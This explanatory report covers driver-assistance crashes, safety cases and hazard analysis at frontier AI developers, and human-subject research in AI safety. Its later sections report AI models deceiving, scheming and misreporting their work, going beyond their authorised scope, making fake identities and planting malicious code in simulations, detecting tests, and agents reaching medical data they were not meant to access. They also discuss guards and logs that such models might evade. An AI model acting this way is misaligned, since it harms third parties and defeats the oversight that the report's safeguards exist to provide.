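NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside more than half, for instance because Autopilot was off, another driver was at fault or there was too little data, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. It concluded from the rest that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with permissive software. The Washington Times (2024) reports that NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

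In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled every car it had made with Autopilot. The repair was a software update, so the recall went quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars (nearly 99%) had received the update by July 2025.

That figure is the number of cars updated and does not measure whether drivers were attentive. One part of the update addressed drivers who accidentally switched off the automatic steering by nudging the wheel and did not notice because the cruise control was still running. A new setting made the cruise control switch off along with the steering, so that the car slowed noticeably. In cars already on the road, however, the setting was off unless the driver turned it on, according to a letter from NHTSA.

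In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a review of whether the repair worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. We cannot tell whether 20 is a lot without knowing how far those cars had driven. The agency's own tests are more informative. When testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

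### Verdicts and settlements

Juries can make a company pay even when a regulator has not acted. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019, and in February 2026 a judge refused to set the verdict aside. According to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Tesla then settled several other cases and faces claims of up to $14.5 billion.

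Tesla settled one lawsuit over a 2023 death that had led to a defect investigation of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Despite its name, that system also requires constant supervision. Tesla settled another lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck on Autopilot. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to proceed. The settlement avoided a trial over Musk's marketing claims, Lambert (2026) notes in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

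These cases shift some of the cost of weak monitoring back to the manufacturer, though years later. Engineers cannot learn from them how long a driver may safely look away, and other companies learn very little from a confidential settlement.

### Which safeguards work

Ford's BlueCruise uses a camera to track the driver's eyes, as the board had wanted other carmakers' systems to do. It allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode still hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither driver braked, and three people were killed.

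In San Antonio, Texas, the camera recorded where the driver looked during the last five seconds. He looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. BlueCruise warned drivers only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and even his shortest glance at the road restarted the count, so the system classed him as attentive.

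The driver in Philadelphia appeared to be looking ahead but was probably using a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position, the camera consistently recorded looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen. The driver was also drunk and doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better eye monitoring might not have been enough.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has stricter criteria for its top ratings. The car must warn drivers who look away for three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so a car that met this standard would probably have warned him more often. But Ford's system had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and he had looked away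 again each time.

| Safeguard | How it helps | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel sensor | Detects the driver's hands | The driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road |
| Camera on the driver | Detects where the driver is looking | Short glances or a well-placed phone can fool it |
| Restriction to suitable roads | Blocks use where the system was not designed to work | It cannot make the driver pay attention |
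| Shared steering | Lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane, which keeps the driver involved | It works only in systems that require hands on the wheel |

The NTSB prefers designs that keep drivers involved over those that only warn them. Cameras are clearly better than steering wheel sensors at detecting distraction, but the studies behind this advice mostly measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands, not how often they crash.

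Ford replied that one of the drivers was impaired and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to Shepardson. Drivers could originally use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. ArcaMax reports that newer versions require it to be on, although it was on in both crashes and did not respond.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning system must track the driver's gaze whether or not the car is steering itself. European cars must also record what their safety systems were doing before a crash.

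The United States has neither requirement. In 2020 the board asked NHTSA to develop a driver monitoring standard with SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA was still presenting research results in November 2025. NHTSA also dropped a plan to propose rules on recording data from partly automated cars. In March 2026 the board asked it again to require both. Six months later a member of Congress urged the agency to act on drivers who fall asleep in Teslas, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

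European rules do not make everything public either. The Dutch authorities have approved Tesla's system under a United Nations regulation, but their file is sealed, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

### Whether the systems reduce crashes overall

Carmakers reply that these systems prevent more crashes than they cause. Tesla, for example, has long published figures in which Teslas using Autopilot travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car.

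Such comparisons can mislead because drivers use the systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that all cars crash once per million miles on city streets and once per three million on highways, with or without automation. If drivers switch the system on only on highways, it will look three times as safe as city driving even though it prevents no crashes. The comparisons can also mislead because Teslas are newer than the average car.

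A fair comparison needs complete crash reports and the number of miles that people drive with the system on. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to collect both. Carmakers have had to report crashes since 2021, but Ford learned of one of the 2024 crashes from an internet message board and of the other from the NTSB. In 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of the company's reports had arrived months after the crashes (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) still relied on redacted federal records.

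The gaps can mislead critics too. After one fatal crash, investigators confirmed that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

The carmakers' case is strongest for automatic emergency braking. NHTSA found that Tesla's version avoided most rear-end collisions on a test track, though not collisions with crossing traffic. But a car can brake in an emergency without also steering for the driver, so the benefits of emergency braking don't show that automatic steering is safe or justify weaker driver monitoring.

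### Driverless cars

Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, so it cannot blame a crash on a driver who should have been watching. It has published an account of its safety case and comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. In those comparisons, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes over more than 100 million driverless miles than human drivers would be expected to have in the same cities.

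This is much better evidence than Tesla's, because Waymo knows how far its cars drive without a human driver and tries to compare similar kinds of driving. It is still the company's own analysis, and it is more informative about injuries than deaths. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a company's cars need to drive several times that distance before the data can show much about deaths.

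A good average can also hide problems in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that by the end of the month the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. California could act against Waymo directly because the company needs the state's permission to run cars without drivers, but a carmaker needs no such permit to sell a car that steers itself while its owner is responsible for watching.

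## Hazard analysis and safety cases at AI developers

Waymo's safety case covers a machine that only drives passengers around particular cities. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to apply the same term to products that people can use for almost anything. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted some of the vocabulary of system safety and begun developing safety cases, one of its tools. There is little public evidence that they employ many safety engineers or give them a say in which models to release.

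### How a safety case works

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to military aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The writers of a safety case make a claim, argue for it and support the argument with evidence. Other people then challenge it.

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table simplifies their sketch and adds an illustrative challenge.

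| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company has sufficiently controlled the risk that its model gives users dangerous help with weapons |
| Argument | The company reduced the risk while building the model, when releasing it and while people use it |
| Evidence | Measurements of how far filtering the training data reduced harmful answers, how many hours testers needed to get round the safeguards, and how well monitoring works |
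| Challenge | The testers may have had less time or skill than a determined attacker |

The argument linking evidence to a safety claim is easy to leave out. Suppose that testers spend 200 hours on a model without getting a dangerous answer. The company can conclude that criminals will not get one either only if the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the criminals. Feakins and colleagues found that this kind of argument was missing from one published framework, which rested its claim that an AI system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence.

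In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe a general weakness of AI testing. They write that evaluators need theories that take them "from something measured to something useful". They also want people to challenge a safety case while others are still writing it. The writers must either refute each specific doubt, called a "defeater", or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The doubts stay in the file so that later readers can see whether someone has already raised an objection. In Bloomfield and Rushby's experience, the AI community uses safety cases less sceptically than this.

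### What the developers publish

Most developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The company tests what a model can do, and a sufficiently dangerous ability triggers stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

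A company uses a threshold to decide when to act, based on what the model can do. In a hazard analysis, engineers instead ask how the model, the people and the surrounding software could cause harm together. Google's quota rightsizer caused a serious outage even though it had no dangerous abilities.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI looked for hazards. Their frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and experts' forecasts, but no systematic method. Google's reliability engineers had been using such a method since 2020, so the knowledge was available within at least one of these companies.

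In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found that none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned the usual engineering protections, such as an independent component that checks a less trusted one. The frameworks relied on testing and on adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. This criticism is now partly out of date. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them to the public.

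Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers generally start the case too late. In the versions they reviewed, a developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also point to design decisions made over many years, and the tests are only one part of their case. An AI developer that worked this way would also have to justify what it removed from the training data and its choice of training method.

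Engineers in established industries also keep a hazard log, which lists every known hazard and what is being done about it. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AI developers do some of this informally in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For example, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would want to know who accepted the remaining risk, and for which uses.

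A safety case written after the decision can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies what the company already wanted to do. The company would then have adopted the method in name only. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse the AI researchers of this, and they praise the rigour of the tests. They are specialists in safety assurance, so they favour their own field's methods, and they don't identify an AI accident that an earlier safety case would have prevented.

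OpenAI has since accepted in principle that the work should begin earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents, but OpenAI was still writing the framework that would formalise them.

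OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is tied to legal requirements, and its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Engineers who wanted to keep one hazard log for both would first have to settle on a definition.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

Researchers have begun to try the methods that the frameworks leave out. Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company does internal research with a model it does not fully trust, and found causes of harm that less structured methods might miss.

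Mylius did not give the same scenario to a second team working without STPA, so we do not know what that team would have missed. Mylius recommends the method as a check on capability thresholds and testing, not as a replacement for them, and suggests that it could take modest effort, citing a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google judged that earlier knowledge of the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

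*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a smaller system, a tool that uses a language model to help engineers carry out STPA. The tool's developers ran STPA on the tool itself, treating the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call as controllers. They found that the tool could fail to log a request to the model, or email a report while the checking software was still showing errors. Two parts of one analysis could come from different versions of the model without anyone knowing. Someone could also steer an analysis by tampering with the system description.

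An analyst can find these hazards, and prevent most of them, without understanding how a language model reaches its answers. One strong fix, for instance, is to block the tool from sending a report until someone has dealt with the errors. But the analysis is much less useful for predicting what the model will write. The developers were also examining their own design, and an outsider might have found other faults.

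Studies that apply system safety and related methods to frontier AI are still rare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a large review led from Oxford, describes the use of these methods as "comparatively limited".

### What practitioners thought of the methods

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewers spent about five minutes explaining each of two methods, STPA and the older failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and ten minutes discussing each. In FMEA, engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores, so a failure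 with scores of 8, 3 and 5 gets 120 and takes priority over one that gets 40.

The practitioners liked the structure. Their own reviews differed from product to product, and they had no agreed definition of a risk. They thought FMEA could guide exercises they already did, and that STPA would make them consider the people and other systems around a model. But STPA was unfamiliar, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they explored it.

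Many of their doubts were about their employers. Companies rewarded product teams for launching products and research teams for publishing papers, so both saw a risk review as a delay. The people who found a risk often worked outside the team that could fix it and lacked the power to make decisions. Some companies let teams choose whether to have a review. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person".

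Perrow gave much the same explanation for badly designed control panels forty years earlier. Giving AI developers a better form to fill in would not change what they are promoted for.

Other doubts were about the technology. A research scientist had found it very hard to get people to write down a model of their entire system, a step STPA requires near the start. Several practitioners asked how either method would work for a language model with many uses, or with none defined yet.

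The interviews recorded the first impressions of 30 people with no expertise in safety engineering, only two of whom were engineers. Four of the seven researchers had positions at Google, and they recruited the first participants through their own contacts. The interviews took place before AI chatbots became mass-market products and focused more on harms such as discrimination than on catastrophes. They are therefore better evidence about the barriers inside technology companies than about how frontier AI developers work today.

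### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The practitioners in 2022 described reviewers who could not stop a launch, but on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its task without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

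The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI had already been putting more resources into safety. In August, after a security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it announced stronger safeguards and a slower pace of development (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%.

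Internal standards can stop a valuable product, and there is no sign that OpenAI needed safety engineers to do this. The decisive tests came from alignment research, the study of how to make AI models do what people intend. OpenAI acted on the results at once, whereas Boeing's designers twice rejected evidence that their knobs were too stiff.

But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. On the day the company shelved that model's successor, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, published its results for Astra. In simulations, the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to their projects. It carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so these rates may not apply to real use.

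If OpenAI judges each model mainly against the previous one, a model can pass because its predecessor was also bad. Aircraft regulators instead set absolute limits, such as requiring that a failure not be expected during the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. OpenAI may have such limits too, but the reported comparison was with the previous model. A safety engineer would have pressed the company to state in advance how much deception it would tolerate and for which uses.

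Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Companies earn more when they have the best model on the market, and a competitor may take advantage of any delay. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI to fix the faults, since it planned to build later versions on the same base model.

A model can also cause harm while its developers are still training or testing it, and a safety review just before release comes too late to prevent that. Jackson describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, targeted outside organisations. In one, they accessed Australian government medical data. The risk of harm during development is a practical reason for OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before a training run continues.

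It is unclear who at OpenAI could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes. Jain explained the decision in public, but that does not show whether she could have made it alone. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. This disagreement makes it hard for outsiders to judge the team's authority.

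Even less is publicly known about how many people on such teams have trained in system safety. A medical device maker has to satisfy human factors specialists at the FDA, and its staff know who those specialists are and how they work. OpenAI seems to have the power to hold back a product, which is a feature of the highest grade of adoption, but to lack the embedded safety specialists who would normally use that power.

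### The objection that AI is too different

AI developers have a better reason than habit or money for ignoring safety engineers. Older safety engineering methods assume that engineers know what a system is for, can list its main hazards, and can test it without the system behaving differently because it is being tested. These assumptions may all be false for frontier AI models.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, grouped in the table below, and explain where each becomes difficult.

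| Steps | Aircraft autopilot | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the environment and what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range | The developer does not know all the uses |
| Find hazards, set safety requirements and check that they cover the hazards | Prevent the nose from pitching down without a command | The hazards depend on the use |
| Specify how the system works and verify that it meets the requirements | Review and test the code | Nobody understands in detail how the trained model works |
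| Put together the safety case | Support a decision on whether the aircraft may fly | Testing alone gives very low confidence |

Engineers verify an autopilot by comparing it with a specification of what it should do in every circumstance. No such specification exists for a model that writes poems, repairs software and gives medical advice. Even if one did, engineers could not check the trained model against it, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from written instructions.

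The hazards also change with each generation of models, so a hazard list for one model may leave out something that only the next can do. OpenAI says AI safety cases cannot easily match those in aviation because of the "emergent complexity" of every new level of capability.

Hazard analysis and safety cases are hardest to apply to models that act strategically. If a model, unlike a valve, behaves better when it is being inspected, a thousand good test results may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Testing for rare harms already has severe statistical limits, even when the tests resemble normal operation. Engineers often add a second component in case the first one fails, but two copies of a model may share the same fault or even cooperate.

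For such reasons, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases. He also thinks that writing them would harm a company's judgement, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply answers the complaint about how people write safety cases, but it doesn't help much with evidence that a model could manipulate.

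### The safety engineers' reply

Bloomfield and Rushby would assess a model in a particular use instead of trying to prove that it is safe by itself. Similarly, the American aviation regulator certifies software only as part of an aircraft, where it has a particular function. An AI developer could choose several representative uses, such as an assistant in a hospital or an agent that edits a company's code, and carry out all eight steps for each. The results would not cover every use, but they would show whether the proposed tests and safeguards are anywhere near good enough.

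Another proposal is to put a "guard" around a component that nobody fully understands. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits using a few measurements, such as pressure and temperature, without following every process in its core. A guard for an AI system would similarly check what the model does and block anything outside set limits. Further layers would provide protection if the guard failed.

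Nuclear engineers plan for hazards that nobody has seen by defining the worst events a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. They do the same for deliberate attacks, so safety engineers have some experience with intelligent opponents, although mostly human ones outside the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security have historically been separate fields, and that their methods have proved difficult to combine in practice.

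Although the objection about specifications is strong when the goal is to certify a general-purpose model for every use, it is a weak reason not to analyse a particular product, because the company building it knows which files the model can read, what it may change and who supervises it. The analysis of the STPA tool identified hazards worth knowing about in this way.

A list of hazards is worth making even though unknown hazards may leave it incomplete. Like AI developers, the missile engineers of the 1950s had little accident history to draw on. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify a system against its requirements. The failures came before verification, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers had not dealt with the consequences of a single faulty sensor. If people miss hazards even in aircraft, AI developers have more reason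 to search for them systematically, though they can be less confident in the result.

The strongest part of the objection concerns strategic behaviour, because a guard has to withstand a model that may look for ways round it. A guard works well when checking an action is easier than understanding why the model took it. A computer can check whether a program has tried to open a forbidden file, but no measurement as simple as a reactor's temperature can establish that a long scientific report is honest. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this uncertain.

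Ziosi and colleagues draw a distinction that helps limit the objection. They separate three kinds of problem: those on which scientists have no agreed answer, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies have not applied what everyone already accepts. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model is not deceiving its testers, but a company can name a risk owner and keep a hazard log without that proof.

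The two faults reported in GPT-6.1 Astra show how much difference this makes. If a model exceeds its authorised scope, engineers can block its access to anything outside that scope, which works whether the model is careless or scheming. If it misreports what it has done, they can check its account against a log that the model cannot alter. The log will show that the model deleted a file, but not whether the reason it gave was the real one.

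## Studies of people in AI safety research

A tamper-proof log of what a model has done is useful only if someone reads it, notices where it differs from the model's own account and decides what to do. Many other AI safeguards depend on people, such as a reviewer who approves an agent's actions or a user who heeds a warning. Human factors specialists test whether people can do such jobs by watching them try. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers seldom do this. They more often run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for a model, or use a second model to simulate the person.

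### The precedent of explainable AI

Researchers in explainable AI build tools that show why a model made a recommendation, for example by highlighting the words that led it to classify a review as positive. They hoped a doctor or judge who could see the reasons would follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people made better decisions with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much more accurate than the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have raised their scores, even if they had not understood the explanation.

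Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 people judge beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations helped no more than showing only the AI's confidence. People who saw an explanation were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

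*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) discusses the possibility that explanations increase over-reliance because people take them as a sign that the AI is generally competent and stop checking it. It describes earlier findings as inconclusive but tending towards more over-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations did help people resist wrong advice. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people to find out which ones work.

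Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 that did, or 0.7%. The true share is probably much higher, because they searched only titles and abstracts for certain phrases. An earlier survey they cite found user tests in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. Even so, most of the field claimed to help people understand AI without checking that it did.

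Bo and colleagues think AI safety could repeat this mistake on a larger scale. Safeguards that rely on a person's judgement could fail just as explanations did, but the comparison does not fit all of AI safety. For example, a block on forbidden files works the same way whoever is watching.

### What researchers do and what they would value

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Among the survey respondents, 32 did technical work (such as training and testing models), 26 did "sociotechnical" work (which includes psychology and social science), 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy and ethical theory.

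The respondents rated how often they did various kinds of research with people, and how much of it they would do if they could. In every discipline, they valued such research more than they practised it. They particularly wanted to study people in real settings rather than in laboratories.

Respondents can say they would like to do more useful research without having to act on it, so this gap is weak evidence of what they would do with more money. Most of them had attended a conference that brings safety and ethics together, and the harshest sceptics of human research may have stayed away. Still, the survey suggests that few researchers reject human research on principle.

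Differences between the disciplines are more informative because everyone answered the same questions. Bo and colleagues described four risks: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. Respondents rated methods for studying each risk, including some methods that involved people. Sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher than the other methods on a five-point scale, and this preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers.

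People in all the disciplines had a weaker preference for human methods when the harm was minor or lay in the future. Together, these estimates imply that technical researchers had almost no preference either way on extinction. That may partly reflect the options they were given, which included interviewing teams that had deployed powerful AI systems and studying a model's internal workings. Someone could favour studying the model without thinking badly of interviews.

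Technical researchers also collaborated with other disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did.

### Time, money and prestige

The respondents also rated how much barriers had affected their own ability to do research with people, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (severely).

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
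| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Not knowing how to run such studies | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

One interviewee had planned a study of people working with AI, using neuroscience methods, that would have cost about $300,000. It ended when the researcher lost a grant. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at "less than a thousand dollars". These are two people's examples, and the usual difference is probably smaller because neuroscience is an expensive way to study people.

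Benchmarks can also be expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, puts the costs of two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for a trial with novices in a biology laboratory. METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them, since this one took a team of four more than a year. The survey is consistent with this. Technical researchers gave not knowing how to run such studies a rating of 1.9 as an obstacle, and sociotechnical researchers gave it 0.9.

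Career effects scored low on average, but they mattered a lot to some interviewees. A woman in a very theoretical research group avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks planned to disguise other work as ordinary AI research. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, was perhaps easier to manipulate than numbers. Boeing's designers showed a similar preference for measurements when they dismissed a complaint about stiff knobs.

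Respondents who cited a lack of time may also have partly meant career pressure. A researcher who has to publish several papers a year can't easily spend two years on one trial, and might well tick "time" rather than "career".

### Two research communities

Researchers who know how to study people tend to work in AI ethics, which deals mostly with present harms such as discrimination. AI safety researchers deal more with misuse and loss of control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. Almost none of the safety papers used participatory methods, in which the people affected by a system help shape the research.

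The researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning that the paper did not seriously discuss the other field or combine the two fields' ideas. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright. The researchers used a language model to sort the papers, and at first its classifications matched their own only moderately well. A paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss the other field, so many of the "disengaged" authors were probably just working on their own topics.

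Roytburg and Miller (2025) found in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that 83% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. They also stress that a few people connect the two, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of that concentration comes from having a few very prolific authors and would occur without any divide.

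Their measure of distance is better evidence. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. This separation is not enormous, but it could still matter to a technical researcher who wants to test a safeguard on people and knows nobody who has run such a test. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that experts in human-centred AI were not easy to find.

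### Large trials of AI's effects on people

Some researchers have recently run large trials anyway. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) combined a large trial with a technical method. The team, several of whom worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a pattern in a model's internal activity that made it behave as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They could make the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting measured amounts of this pattern.

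Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People who talked to the warmer versions became more attached and felt sadder when conversations ended. A month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

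AI companies often train models on what users like in a short conversation, which would favour the warmer versions. A benchmark could have measured how warm each version was, but it could not have shown that people would enjoy the model less over time while becoming more attached to it.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi and Fang, 2026) describes a related study done with OpenAI, in which people talked to an AI about personal issues for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preference for seeking support from other people fell by 10.3%, and their preference for seeking it from AI rose by 11.6%. These changes in preference don't show that they saw less of their friends.

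Researchers can also follow people who already use these products, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. The researchers adjusted their results for the dropouts, but no adjustment can fully correct for them.

The $1.9 million biology trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models with high benchmark scores help novices with practical laboratory work. By early 2025 one OpenAI model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete tasks related to making a virus. About half could use leading AI models and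 the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. METR writes that this surprised most experts, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. But there were only nine successes in total, so the trial, like medical trials of rare harms, could not measure the effect precisely. Its margin of error ran from AI making success about four times less likely to making it 2.6 times more likely. The partial results favoured AI more, with a larger share of the AI group reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. AI therefore probably helped somewhat, and the models available now are much stronger than those of mid-2025.

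### Models that change during the study

Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. Developers usually release a model within a few days to a few weeks of finishing it, so they can't wait for a trial of this kind.

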